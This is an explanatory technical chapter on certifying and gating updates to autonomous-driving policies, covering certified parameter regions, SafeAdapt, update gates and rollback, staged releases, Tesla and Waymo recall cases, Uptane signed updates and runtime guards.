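Every new candidate needs new tests, and the chance of accepting a bad one grows with the number tested. The alternative is to prove once that every policy in a range of parameter values meets a stated specification, then keep every later update inside that range, called a certified parameter region. An update inside the region needs no further proof on that specification, whatever data or training method produced it.

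Checking whether an update lies inside the region is a range check. The ordinary range check described earlier allowed a short gap together with gentle braking, but every combination of values in a certified region has to be safe.

### A braking rule with two parameters

Suppose a policy brakes in a certain situation if 2a + b is positive, where 2 is a sensor reading and a and b are the policy's parameters. The incumbent has a = 1.0 and b = −0.5, so its margin is 1.5 and it brakes.

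Now let each parameter vary by up to *h* in either direction. The margin is lowest when both parameters are at their minimum:

2(1.0 − h) + (−0.5 − h) = 1.5 − 3h

The margin is positive for any *h* below 0.5. With *h* = 0.45, it is at least 0.15, so every policy with *a* between 0.55 and 1.45 and *b* between −0.95 and −0.05 brakes.

Suppose training proposes a = 0.2 and b = −0.6. The margin is −0.2, so the car would not brake. Projection moves the update to the nearest point in the box by clipping each parameter to its range. This raises a to 0.55 and leaves b at −0.6, so the margin becomes 0.5 and the car brakes.

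Clipping may stop the policy from doing what it was trained to do. It also changes some updates that were already safe. For example, the point a = 0.4, b = 0.5 has a margin of 1.3, but it lies outside the box, so clipping moves it to (0.55, −0.05).

### The locally invariant domain

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, extend this idea to neural networks. They define a locally invariant domain as a connected region T of parameter space that contains the current parameters and satisfies

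E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

Here θ′ is any set of parameters in the region, x is an input from the original task and y is its correct answer. The function φ scores the model's output, where lower is better, and δ is the worst acceptable average score. In the experiments, φ is the error rate.

A region that contains only the current parameters meets this definition but allows no updates, so the aim is to find the largest region. Searching over every possible shape is intractable, so in practice the search is limited to simple shapes, such as a box with a lower and an upper limit for each parameter.

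#### Bounding the output

Interval bound propagation certifies a box by replacing each number in the network's calculation with a range. In the braking example, a lies between 0.55 and 1.45, so 2a lies between 1.1 and 2.9. Adding b gives a margin between 0.15 and 2.85.

A network repeats this layer by layer. If a weight has centre *w* and radius *r*, and its input has centre *z* and radius *s*, their product lies within

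wz ± (|w|s + r|z| + rs)

The method adds up these ranges for each neuron and applies the activation function to both ends of the total. This works for any function that never falls as its input rises, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. At the output, the method takes the lowest possible score for the correct answer and the highest possible score for every other answer. If the correct answer still scores highest, every model in the box gets that example right. The calculation takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

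#### Searching for the largest box

The search maximises the size of the box while keeping its worst-case score within the limit. It combines the two aims in one expression:

L = size of box + λ(δ − worst-case score)

The search alternates between two steps. It adjusts the sides of the box to increase L, then adjusts λ, the penalty for exceeding the limit. If the worst-case score is above δ, the search raises λ, which forces the box to shrink. Accuracy changes in jumps, which this kind of search can't handle, so the search instead uses the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The final certificate uses the true accuracy.

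In the braking example, if *a* can vary by *p* and *b* by *q*, the box is safe as long as 2*p* + *q* stays below 1.5. Its area, 4*pq*, approaches a maximum of 1.125 at *p* = 0.375 and *q* = 0.75, compared with 1.0 for the largest square. The search gives *b* more room because changing *a* affects the margin twice as much as changing *b*.

The largest box isn't always the most useful one. Suppose the car-following incumbent keeps a time gap of 2 seconds and brakes at 5.5 m/s². With the same emergency as before, in which both cars travel at 30 m/s and the one in front brakes at 6 m/s², both of these boxes contain the incumbent and are safe throughout:

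| Box | Time gap | Braking | Distance to spare in the worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible braking | 1.8 to 2 s | 4 to 6 m/s² | 1.5 m |
| Flexible gap | 0.8 to 2 s | 5.4 to 6 m/s² | 0.7 m |

The second box has almost twice the area, but it is useless for an update meant to make braking gentler.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues had the same problem. Their search was still finding larger boxes after 1,000 steps, but the boxes found early left more room to learn the next task. They therefore save several boxes, certify each one, and project an update onto whichever is closest or performs best on the new data.

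A small sample of the next task helps much more. In one test on handwritten digits, a model confined to an ordinary box reached 20% accuracy on its second task. Using such a sample to choose which 82.5% of the parameters to freeze raised accuracy to 73%. Without the sample, freezing parameters achieved at most 39%. Before certifying a region for a driving policy, engineers should therefore have some idea of what future updates will need.

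#### From examples to a guarantee

The calculation covers only the examples it includes, so a guarantee about all similar inputs has to allow for sampling error. For an error rate, the allowance at confidence 1 − β with *N* independent examples is

√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

With 3,000 examples and 95% confidence, this is 2.2 percentage points. If every model in the box gets all 3,000 right, the true error rate is below 2.2%. The zero-failure formula from the previous section also applies, because each example either passes for the whole box or does not, and it gives 0.1%. Both formulas require examples that were not used to choose the box.

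One certificate covers every policy in the box, which is an advantage over repeated testing. Twenty updates inside the box share the single chance of error that the original certificate allowed.

However, the guarantee covers an average. If δ allows a 5% error rate, an update can fail on any 5% of the examples, including ones the incumbent passed. An absolute limit requires the specification to hold in every scenario separately.

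#### Repeated updates and larger networks

When a model learns several tasks in turn, each task gets its own box, and later updates have to stay in the overlap. The overlap can only shrink, and once it is empty, the team must either stop learning or compute new boxes from stored data. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022) describes an earlier method, InterContiNet, that also keeps each new set of parameter ranges inside the previous one. In Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' tests, InterContiNet's ranges often shrank so much that the model could hardly learn.

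The new method preserved earlier skills about as well as the usual techniques against catastrophic forgetting, and sometimes better, while also guaranteeing a minimum level of performance on them. The extra computing time was moderate. Learning two tasks involving digits took 43 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training, and finding the box took 13 of the 43 seconds.

But only the digit classifier, with two small convolutional layers and an output layer, had a box for the whole network. For colour photographs, the team certified only the final part of a ResNet18 network, and for text, only a single layer on top of a frozen language model. Interval bounds get looser as networks become deeper and wider, and errors in the early layers affect everything after them, so the early layers of a deep network can end up with almost no room to change.

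### SafeAdapt

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the locally invariant domain to policies that choose actions. An engineer first supplies a rule U(s, a), which equals 1 if taking action *a* in state *s* could lead to an unsafe state in the next step, and 0 otherwise. A state is safety-critical if at least one of its actions is unsafe.

A program then lists every safety-critical state with its safe actions. It lists all of them because a sample of the states the old policy visits would not represent the states an updated policy visits, a problem that image classifiers don't have.

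The policy gives each action a probability and takes the most probable one. SafeAdapt requires the probabilities of the safe actions to add up to more than M/(1 + M), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any safety-critical state. If M is 2, the total must exceed 2/3. At least one safe action then has a probability of more than 1/3, and the unsafe actions together have less than 1/3, so the most probable action is safe.

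Below the threshold, the total probability of the safe actions doesn't determine whether a policy takes a safe one. Suppose the first two of three actions are safe. A policy with probabilities of 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40 has a safe total of 0.60 and takes a safe action. A policy with 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39 has a higher safe total, 0.61, but takes the unsafe action because it is the most probable. SafeAdapt therefore rejects some safe policies in order to be certain about the ones it accepts.

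The main theorem states that if interval bound propagation shows the total staying above the threshold in every safety-critical state throughout the box, every policy in the box takes a safe action in all of those states. Clipping the parameters after each training step keeps every intermediate version safe as well. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

1. The states and actions are discrete and finite, so a program can check them all.
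2. Every safety-critical state has at least one safe action.
3. The original policy already exceeds the threshold.
4. In use, the policy always takes its most probable action.

#### Results in two grid worlds

Anisimov and colleagues tested the method in two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the policy has to cross a 4 × 4 grid without falling into a hole. In Poisoned Apple, it collects safe apples and avoids poisoned ones on a 5 × 5 grid. Each policy learned a source task and then adapted to a second task with the holes or apples in different places.

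The comparison included unconstrained fine-tuning and elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for the earlier task. The table gives averages over ten random seeds. The two safety columns refer to the source task after adaptation.

| Environment and method | Critical states with a safe action | Safe runs | Reward, source task | Reward, second task |
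|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, unconstrained | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, unconstrained | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, a few bad decisions were enough to make most policies fail. Unconstrained fine-tuning kept 88% of the critical states safe, but nine of the ten policies fell into a hole on the source task because the unsafe states were on their route. EWC helped, but a large enough reward on the new task can outweigh its penalty, as can also happen with DTCCL.

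In Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt and the other two methods all avoided every poisoned apple on the source task. The other two would have made unsafe decisions only in states that their policies did not reach, so SafeAdapt's advantage would matter only if something, such as a different starting position, led the policy to those states.

The guarantee became more expensive on a larger Frozen Lake. On an 8 × 8 grid, unconstrained fine-tuning was safe in only 49% of critical states and had no safe runs. SafeAdapt remained safe in all of them, but it reached the goal of the second task in 88% of runs, while both other methods always reached it. (A rate of 88% corresponds to seven runs out of eight, although the paper states ten seeds.)

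The guarantee covers only the source task. The labels describe where the original holes were, so the policy can still fall into the new ones, during training or afterwards. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the policy is useful, since a policy that moves back and forth between two safe squares forever satisfies it.

### What driving would require

These are grid worlds with a few dozen squares and four possible actions, and the policy is always given its exact position. A car-following policy meets none of these conditions.

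#### Continuous states and uncertain perception

Each state in the car-following example includes at least a gap and two speeds. Recording gaps up to 150 metres in steps of 0.1 metres, and speeds up to 40 m/s in steps of 0.1 m/s, already gives 240 million states. A computer could check that many for a small network, but the policy might still behave differently at an unchecked state between two of them.

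A proof therefore has to cover ranges of states and parameters at the same time. Suppose the sensor reading in the braking example can be anything from 1.5 to 2.5, and the car has to brake throughout that range. The worst margin is now 1.5(1.0 − h) + (−0.5 − h) = 1.0 − 2.5h, so *h* has to stay below 0.4. The centre-and-radius formula gives a more conservative bound of 1.0 − 3.5h, which certifies the box only if *h* is below 0.29 and so excludes more than a quarter of the permissible change.

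Perception error has the same effect, because the true gap may be anywhere within a range around the measured one. With a camera, the range of images the policy might receive is also hard to describe. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, studied this problem for small networks that steer a simulated car directly from camera images. They kept the parameters fixed and varied the visibility. For each of 133 positions on one road, they blended a clear image with one in fog, at night or in low sun, then bounded the steering error for every strength of the disturbance.

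Checking only the clear and full-strength images would have passed a policy whose worst error came at an intermediate strength. The study also shows that the right range is hard to choose. A standard physical model of fog produced fairly realistic images, but the network reacted to them far more strongly than to the simulator's own fog, so the team abandoned the model. They also left out rain because it changes randomly from frame to frame.

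At 20 mph, the car had 0.67 metres to spare on each side of its lane, which allowed a lasting steering error of about 0.84 degrees. The permissible error falls with the square of the speed, so at 30 m/s the same formula would allow only about 0.07 degrees. Certifying a box of parameter values for such a policy would require proving that the steering error stays within that limit for every image in the range and every value in the box.

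#### Deep networks and loose bounds

One problem with large networks is that many small weight changes add up. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs of size 1 and a margin of 1.5, changing each weight by 0.0015 in the worst direction removes the whole margin. A better method of calculation can't avoid this, because the parameter range does contain an unsafe policy.

The other problem is that interval bounds ignore how neurons' values depend on each other. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) gives an example in which two neurons can each reach 3.1, but never together, because they respond to opposite inputs. Interval arithmetic allows for both peaking at once, so it bounds the next neuron at 12.4, while the true maximum is 6.2.

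Tighter methods reduce this error but take longer. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using a leading tool to prove properties of controllers, including which states a system can reach. Anisimov and colleagues note that such methods could replace interval bounds in SafeAdapt.

The networks also have to be small. Ghalan and colleagues trained a large network and then taught smaller ones to imitate it, because only the small ones were practical to verify. The largest had 101,888 ReLU units. With the same number of units, deeper networks had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide as shallower ones. A company may therefore have to accept a less capable driving policy to get a certified region for all of it, or certify only a small final part and freeze the rest.

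#### Limits that depend on other road users

SafeAdapt's labels cover only the next step. This is enough on a frozen lake, where the policy can turn away from a hole at the last square. A car travelling at 30 m/s covers 3 metres in a tenth of a second but needs 75 metres to stop at 6 m/s². Labelling an action unsafe only if it caused a collision in the next step would therefore warn far too late. Engineers would have to treat a state as unsafe as soon as full braking could no longer prevent a collision.

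A TTC limit causes a further difficulty because the car doesn't fully control TTC. If a van pulls in 15 metres ahead and is 8 m/s slower, TTC is already 1.9 seconds, below the 3-second limit whatever the car does. That state has no safe action, which violates the theorem's second assumption.

One approach is to model the car and its surroundings together and calculate every state they could reach. *Closing the Loop* (2026) includes an emergency braking problem of this kind, in which the car must stop before it reaches an obstacle, with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 m/s. However, the obstacle is stationary, and an image generator with four adjustable variables replaces the camera. Moving traffic would add many more possibilities. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study in medical dosing, notes that errors in such calculations compound with every step, so the guarantees cover only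 a limited time.

The same paper describes a more promising approach, called VerSAILLE. Engineers first prove that a control rule is safe for an unlimited time, without reference to any network. They then derive a condition that a network must meet in each state, and any network that meets it has the same guarantee.

For car following, the rule could be the braking response that RSS requires when the gap is too short. The condition to prove would then concern the car's response to the current state instead of future traffic, and interval bounds can check it across a box of parameters. The car can meet this condition even after a van cuts in. The guarantee would still depend on the assumed braking of the vehicle ahead and on an accurate measurement of the gap. It would cover only the RSS rule, so the gate would still have to test the 3-second limit separately.

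### Reusing an old proof after an update

Cheng and Yan avoid having to predict future updates. Their method verifies the candidate after training but reuses the incumbent's proof to save time.

The original proof records a range of possible values after each layer of the incumbent. The method checks separately whether each layer of the candidate keeps every value from the range before it within the recorded range after it. If every layer passes and the final output is within the safe limits, the old proof also holds for the candidate. Each check involves only one layer, so the checks can run in parallel and use exact methods that would be too slow for the whole network.

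Cheng and Yan tried this on a one-tenth-scale vehicle that used a neural network and camera images to choose a point to steer towards. In the best case, the new proof took 0.16% as long as the original. The method suits small adjustments, because a large one is likely to push some layer outside its recorded range. A candidate that fails the check may still be safe, but it needs a new proof.

This approach doesn't restrict training or clip its result, but the team can't know whether the old proof applies to the candidate until training is finished. Either way, the proof is about the network's output for a given set of images, so it doesn't by itself show that the vehicle stays on the road.

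### Why constrained training is not a certificate

Constrained training also builds safety limits into learning, but it usually tries to maximise reward while keeping the policy's expected cost below a set limit. The cost is a number that rises with each unsafe event. As with the training penalties described earlier, keeping to this limit in training proves nothing about the finished policy.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization*, Wen, Duan and colleagues (2020) applied this approach to two simulated driving tasks and called their algorithm "approximately safe". In the lane-keeping task, the cars stayed in their lane throughout training in all five runs. In the other task, one policy controlled three cars at a junction without traffic lights. Each collision added 50 to the cost, and the limit on the expected cost was 5. If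 later events were weighted the same as earlier ones, a policy that crashed in one of every ten crossings would meet that limit. Wen and colleagues regard a cost closer to the limit as better, because caution makes the crossing slower.

More recent methods do better but have the same gap. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested five methods on a car braking for a stationary obstacle from 15 combinations of distance and speed. Three of the four established methods failed to stop in time from at least one combination. The fourth always stopped in time, but its average penalty for braking effort and remaining speed was 39% above the optimum. The paper's own method also always stopped in time, and its penalty was 1% above the optimum.

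The method estimates the long-term risk of each state and removes the part of a training step that would increase it. When increasing reward conflicts with reducing risk, a small enough step provably improves both. But the proof concerns average risk over the starting states and assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from samples. In four simulated navigation tasks, the finished policies still broke a safety constraint in 0.3% to 4.9% of episodes. That was better than most of the alternatives, but a policy trained this way still has to go through the gate like any other candidate.

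## What happens when an update violates a limit

When a candidate update fails the gate, the team can reject it, apply only part of the change, allow the new version only in conditions where it passed, or send it back for more training. The right choice depends mainly on how well the team understands the failure.

### Choosing a response before activation

While the cause of the violation is unknown, the sensible default is to refuse the update and keep the current policy in service. If the current policy fails the same scenario, it also needs a restriction, such as a lower maximum speed, until a later update fixes the fault.

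Shrinking the update can work when a few parameters have moved too far in a reasonable direction. Take the earlier emergency, in which the car in front brakes hard from 30 m/s. An update shortens the following gap and softens the braking:

| Version | Time gap | Braking | Room to stop | Distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 2 s | 5 m/s² | 135 m | 105 m | Stops with 30 m to spare |
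| Half the update | 1.4 s | 4.5 m/s² | 117 m | 115 m | Stops with 2 m to spare |
| Full update | 0.8 s | 4 m/s² | 99 m | 127.5 m | Collides |

Applying half the update narrowly avoids the collision, and only in this emergency. Halving every weight change in a neural network doesn't necessarily halve the change in driving, so the resulting policy is a new candidate that needs the full set of tests. Projecting the weights onto a certified parameter region avoids retesting only for the specification that the certificate covers.

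A third option is to admit the candidate only on some roads or at some speeds. In the earlier wet-road example, the candidate braked too late for a stationary queue. If the car is limited to 90 km/h in the wet and still starts braking at 105 metres, it stops with 27 metres to spare and its TTC never falls below about 3.7 seconds. But this works only if the car detects the wet road in time to slow down. Restricting the domain also leaves fewer test scenarios as evidence. If only 1,200 of 3,000 clean scenarios fall inside the permitted domain, the zero-failure bound on the violation rate rises from 0.1% to 0.25%.

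Retraining is appropriate when the failures have a common cause that more examples could address, such as vans cutting in at short range. The failed scenarios then become training data, so the gate needs new scenarios to replace them. If the fault is in the code around the policy, retraining is the wrong fix and may only hide the fault.

### What a refusal leaves on the vehicle

After a refusal, the vehicle must be running a complete, approved version. This may not happen if the refusal comes late, for instance because a check on the vehicle finds a damaged file halfway through installation.

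An interrupted installation could leave the car with the candidate's short following gap and the incumbent's gentle braking, a combination that can cause a crash even if each version is safe on its own. Vehicles commonly keep two storage areas to prevent this. The vehicle writes the candidate to the spare area, checks the whole set of files, and switches to it in a single step at the next start. If a check fails, the incumbent is still intact in the other area.

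If the policy learns on the vehicle, the team also has to reset the learning process. Otherwise, learning may continue from the rejected parameters and produce another update with the same fault.

The log should contain enough for someone else to repeat the decision:

- exact fingerprints of the candidate and incumbent files
- the versions of the limits, simulator and scenarios, with the random seeds
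- the margin on each limit and every pass-to-fail case
- the number of candidates already tested
- the decision, the reason and the person who approved any exception
- the version that each vehicle confirmed it was running afterwards

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends tamper-evident records for software agents built on language models. A safety gate needs them too, because the people who want a candidate update released may be able to edit its log.

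### A gate and a rollback tested on robot arms

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, measured what a gate and a rollback catch and what their drawbacks are, using simulated robot arms instead of vehicles. A fixed control layer calls on separately trained skill modules, and a registry keeps the earlier version of each module in case the new one does worse.

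The task was to fit a peg into a hole using two arms. In three of 13 training rounds, the team deliberately damaged the candidate by adding random noise to its parameters. They repeated this with four random seeds, which gave 12 damaged candidates for each of three release rules:

- **No gate:** every candidate enters service.
- **Gate:** the candidate and the incumbent each attempt 30 new episodes. The candidate enters service if its average reward is no more than 10% below the incumbent's.
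- **Rollback:** every candidate enters service, but the previous version returns if the reward in service falls more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.

| Result | No gate | Gate | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged candidates caught | None | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Average drop in reward in service | 14.5% | None | 17.6% |
| Clean candidates refused | None | 22.5 ± 26.3% | None |
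| Extra evaluations per round | None | 2 | None |

Qin and colleagues chose enough noise to push the candidates well past the 10% threshold, and the measured losses ranged from 16% to 36%. The gate's perfect record therefore shows that the mechanism works, but not how well it would detect a subtle fault.

The refusal rate for clean candidates is more informative. The gate refused none of them with two of the seeds, 40% with the third and 50% with the fourth, which explains the large standard deviation. "Clean" means only that the team added no noise. Ordinary training can also make a policy worse, so some of these refusals may have been correct. Qin and colleagues say this when they report the figure, but later call the refused versions "good candidates", which the experiment can't establish.

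Rollback never triggered on a clean version. It missed three times, all on one seed, with losses of 6.0%, 9.5% and 13.4%, which were within the 15% tolerance. In a separate test with weaker noise, Qin and colleagues found that losses from the mildest levels of damage never triggered the detector.

The refusal rate itself doesn't carry over to vehicles, because it depends on the task, the noise in the rewards and the threshold. Several features of the design do:

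- **The gate should come before rollback**, which can react only once a bad version is in service.
- **A relative tolerance allows a slow decline.** Five successive updates that each lose 9% would all pass the 10% rule, but together they would lose 38%, which is why the gate also needs the comparison with an older approved version.
- **Absolute limits need far more than 30 episodes.** Even if all 30 were clean, they would be compatible with a violation rate of almost 10%.
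- **Rollback has to restore the records as well as the parameters.** After a rollback in this study, a module's record of its best reward could still refer to the withdrawn version, which would distort its next comparison.

### Releasing in stages

Even a good gate misses some faults, so it is safer to install an accepted update on a small part of the fleet first and compare those vehicles with the rest. If both groups drive in the same cities and weather, a difference between them probably comes from the update, whereas a difference from last month's driving might only reflect the start of winter.

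The team should write down the conditions for stopping a release before it begins. For the car-following policy, the team could halt installation after any collision that the new version may have caused, or if time to collision falls below 3 seconds in a larger share of cut-ins than with the version it replaces. More frequent interventions by the runtime guard would be another warning, because the guard's threshold is 1.5 seconds, half the gate's limit.

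These conditions also need a measure of whether the cars still do their job. Qin and colleagues built a safety layer for their robots and at first judged it by how many violations it prevented. It prevented 98% to 100% of them on five of six tasks, but mostly by replacing the robot's commands with zeros, which it did on 75% to 100% of steps because of a forbidden zone in the middle of the workspace. The robots never completed a task with the layer on, though even without it they succeeded on only one task, 2% of the time. A driving update that makes cars stop in live lanes could look equally good if judged only by counts of speeding and short gaps.

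When a stop condition is met, the team cancels the remaining installations and then makes the harder decision of what to do with the cars that already have the new version. Rollback is a good choice if the previous version doesn't have the fault and still suits current conditions. Otherwise, the team can restrict where the cars drive or disable the affected feature while it prepares a repair.

### Why a car shouldn't switch versions in mid-manoeuvre

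An order to roll back to the older policy may reach a car halfway through a lane change. The older policy would then take over at a position and speed it might never have reached itself. It may steer the car back into the original lane just as another vehicle moves into the space.

The new policy may also have information that the old one lacks. Some policies keep a memory of recent observations, such as a motorcycle that has disappeared behind a lorry. If the old version starts with an empty memory, or can't read the new version's format, it can't take the motorcycle into account. Loading a large network also takes time. At 30 m/s, a car travels 30 metres without a new command during a one-second interruption.

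Qin and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of the cost of switching. They had four separately trained policies take turns controlling the arms, switching every 62 steps. In episodes where the policies inserted the peg, they kept it in place until the end 2.3% of the time on average. A single policy with the same total training did so 73.4% of the time. In a further test of the four policies, letting whichever one inserted the peg keep control raised the share from 7% to 57%.

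These were four different policies rather than two versions of one, so we can infer little about driving from the size of the effect. The failure is still relevant because a policy that can complete a task alone may ruin a task that another policy has almost finished.

A vehicle can switch versions more safely while parked. If the fault is too serious to wait until the end of the trip, the vehicle can slow down, leave the motorway or make a safe stop before switching, with the runtime guard active throughout. The team should test this procedure along with the candidate policy, since a faulty policy may have to carry it out.

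### What recall reports show

A software recall can result from a fault that has been there for years, rather than from an update that made the driving worse. The term "update regression" therefore applies here only where the official report attributes the fault to a particular release.

#### Tesla's false braking in October 2021

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent release 2021.36.5.2 to a limited group of drivers testing its Full Self-Driving beta. By the next morning, drivers were reporting false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking. Tesla attributed the fault to the release in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021).

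The release had broken communication between two chips when a car woke from a standby mode. The neural networks that process video then ran irregularly and could assign other vehicles a negative velocity, which could trigger braking. The cause was a software error, although it showed up in the networks' output. A gate that tested only the networks' parameters in a simulator could easily have missed it.

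Within hours, Tesla cancelled the release on cars that hadn't installed it. On affected cars, it disabled the warnings and automatic braking, restored the nearest available software version, or did both. Engineers reproduced the fault that evening, tested a fix overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. The recall covered 11,728 vehicles. Tesla received 39 reports that were or might be related to the fault, and knew of no crashes or injuries.

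The response was fast, partly because drivers noticed the fault immediately. But disabling automatic emergency braking also removed a protection, so it was suitable only as a stopgap.

In another case, Tesla deliberately released a behaviour that was unsafe. According to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, version 2020.40.4.10 let cars pass through all-way stop junctions at up to 5.6 mph under certain conditions. A later release removed the feature. Because Tesla had intended the behaviour, the problem was a bad limit rather than a regression, and a gate would have caught it only if its limits required a full stop.

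#### Waymo's school buses

The school bus fault described earlier is also an update regression, because Waymo attributed it to the release of 20 August 2025. The chronology that Waymo gave NHTSA shows a much slower response than Tesla's:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| 22 September | First known event, found through monitoring |
| October | Engineers identify the cause and develop a fix |
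| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue the fix outside its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches the fleet in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |

The last of the 12 citations came on 14 November, during the staged release of the fix. Releasing a fix gradually limits how many vehicles are affected if the fix is faulty, but it leaves some vehicles with the known fault for longer. Waymo could in principle have gone back to the release before August, which didn't show the behaviour, but in its report it neither mentions a rollback nor explains why it chose a new version instead.

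The fix may not have been enough. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining an incident with an Austin school bus on 12 January 2026 and other similar incidents. The January incident happened almost two months after every affected car had received the new software. Its cause is still under investigation, so it doesn't count as a second regression. But it shows why a repair should go through the gate like any other candidate and be tested on variations of the failed scenario as well as exact copies.

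#### Would a small first stage have caught them?

The two cases allow a rough estimate of how much a staged release can detect. Tesla received about one report for every 300 cars over two days. If it had first released the update to a random 1% of those cars, it would have had about a one in three chance of receiving a report in that time, and with 10% it would have received about four reports.

Waymo's 12 citations came from a fleet of 3,067 cars over about 50 days, or roughly one per 12,800 car-days. A two-week first stage on 1% of the fleet would have had only about a 3% chance of a citation, and even a stage on 10% would have had a chance below 30%.

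Citations understate the number of events, and internal monitoring should find more, as it did on 22 September. The comparison still shows that a first stage with no reported problems is weak evidence that a rare fault is absent. Waymo would have learned more by monitoring every encounter between the new version and a school bus than by waiting for complaints.

#### Faults with no earlier version to return to

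In April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to stop operating its cars at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. The affected systems date back to March 2022 and Waymo did not blame a particular release, so there is no sign that a rollback would have helped.

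Waymo used restrictions again when its cars entered freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April, in which cars drove past signs closing the entry ramps. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and started returning cars to freeways on 25 June. It did not attribute these events to a software release either.

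Similar problems returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, California then barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, and the company halted freeway service across the US. Waymo was still working on a remedy in late November. Neither article attributes the incidents to a particular release.

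Restricting the operational design domain reduced the immediate risk in each case without waiting for new software. Deciding whether to lift a restriction is harder, because lifting it exposes the public to the same situations again. That step should therefore have its own gate decision. For closed lanes, the tests would have to cover ramp signs, gaps between cones and police roadblocks, since a repair for one may not work for the others.

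### Signed updates and deliberate rollback

A manufacturer that can replace the software in every car needs to keep attackers from doing the same, and the basic protection is a digital signature. The manufacturer calculates a short fingerprint of the update file and signs it with a secret key. The car checks the signature with a matching public key. If anyone has changed the file, its fingerprint no longer matches the signed one, and the car rejects the update.

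A valid signature shows who approved the file and that it hasn't changed since, but not that the policy drives safely. The manufacturer should therefore sign a candidate for release only after the gate accepts it. A signature also stays valid after someone finds a security hole in the signed version, so an attacker could send a car that old version and exploit the hole.

Uptane is an open framework for vehicle updates that addresses this problem. Researchers at New York University, the University of Michigan and the Southwest Research Institute developed it from The Update Framework, a similar system for ordinary software. It divides authority between two repositories:

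- The **image repository** lists every approved file, with its fingerprint and the hardware it suits. The manufacturer can keep the keys that approve files offline, where they are harder to steal.
- The **director repository** tells each vehicle which files to install. Its keys stay online because it has to answer individual vehicles.

A computer that performs Uptane's full verification installs a file only if the two repositories agree about it, so an attacker who takes over the director can choose among approved files but can't add a malicious one. Uptane allows small computers in the car to do a weaker check, of the director's instructions only, but the computer that runs the driving policy should perform the full one. Each vehicle also sends back a signed list of its installed versions, which the gate can record in its log to confirm the result of an update or refusal.

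Uptane has two defences against a forced downgrade. The signed instructions carry a version number and an expiry date, and the car rejects any that have expired or have a lower number than the last set it accepted. This stops an attacker from replaying old instructions. Each file can also have a release counter, and the car rejects a file whose counter is lower than that of the installed one. This limits even an attacker who controls the director.

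A legitimate rollback is still possible if the manufacturer raises the release counter only when an update closes a serious security hole. For example:

| Version | Change | Release counter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Original driving policy | 4 |
| 11 | Shorter following gap | 4 |
| 12 | Later braking, and a security fix | 5 |

If version 11 follows too closely, the director can issue new instructions to install version 10. The car accepts them because the two versions have equal counters. If version 12 brakes too late, the car refuses to return to either earlier version, because both have the security hole.

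The manufacturer then needs a version 13 that combines version 11's driving policy with the security fix and has a counter of 5. This new combination has to pass the gate, because a change in one component can make another unsafe, as Waymo's school bus fault showed. It is better to build and test version 13 before releasing version 12, so an approved fallback is ready if the new driving policy fails.

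## Enforcing limits while the vehicle drives

Every version of a driving policy, including one a vehicle has just rolled back to, will meet situations that no gate tested. The runtime guard has to handle these with only a fraction of a second for each command, so engineers have to work out beforehand which situations the car can still escape.

### From a proposed command to an executed one

A typical guard repeats four steps many times a second:

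1. The policy proposes a command or a short trajectory.
2. The guard predicts where the car and nearby road users will be if the car carries it out.
3. The guard checks the predicted state against its limits.
4. It passes the proposal unchanged, corrects it to the nearest acceptable one, or replaces it with an emergency manoeuvre.

The Simplex architecture is the classic way to organise this enforcement. It dates from the 1990s, when engineers wanted to upgrade the software of running control systems without trusting each new version completely. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a simple controller stands by. The simple controller has so few functions that engineers can analyse all of its behaviour. A decision module switches control to the simple controller just before the system would reach a state that the simple controller couldn't keep safe.

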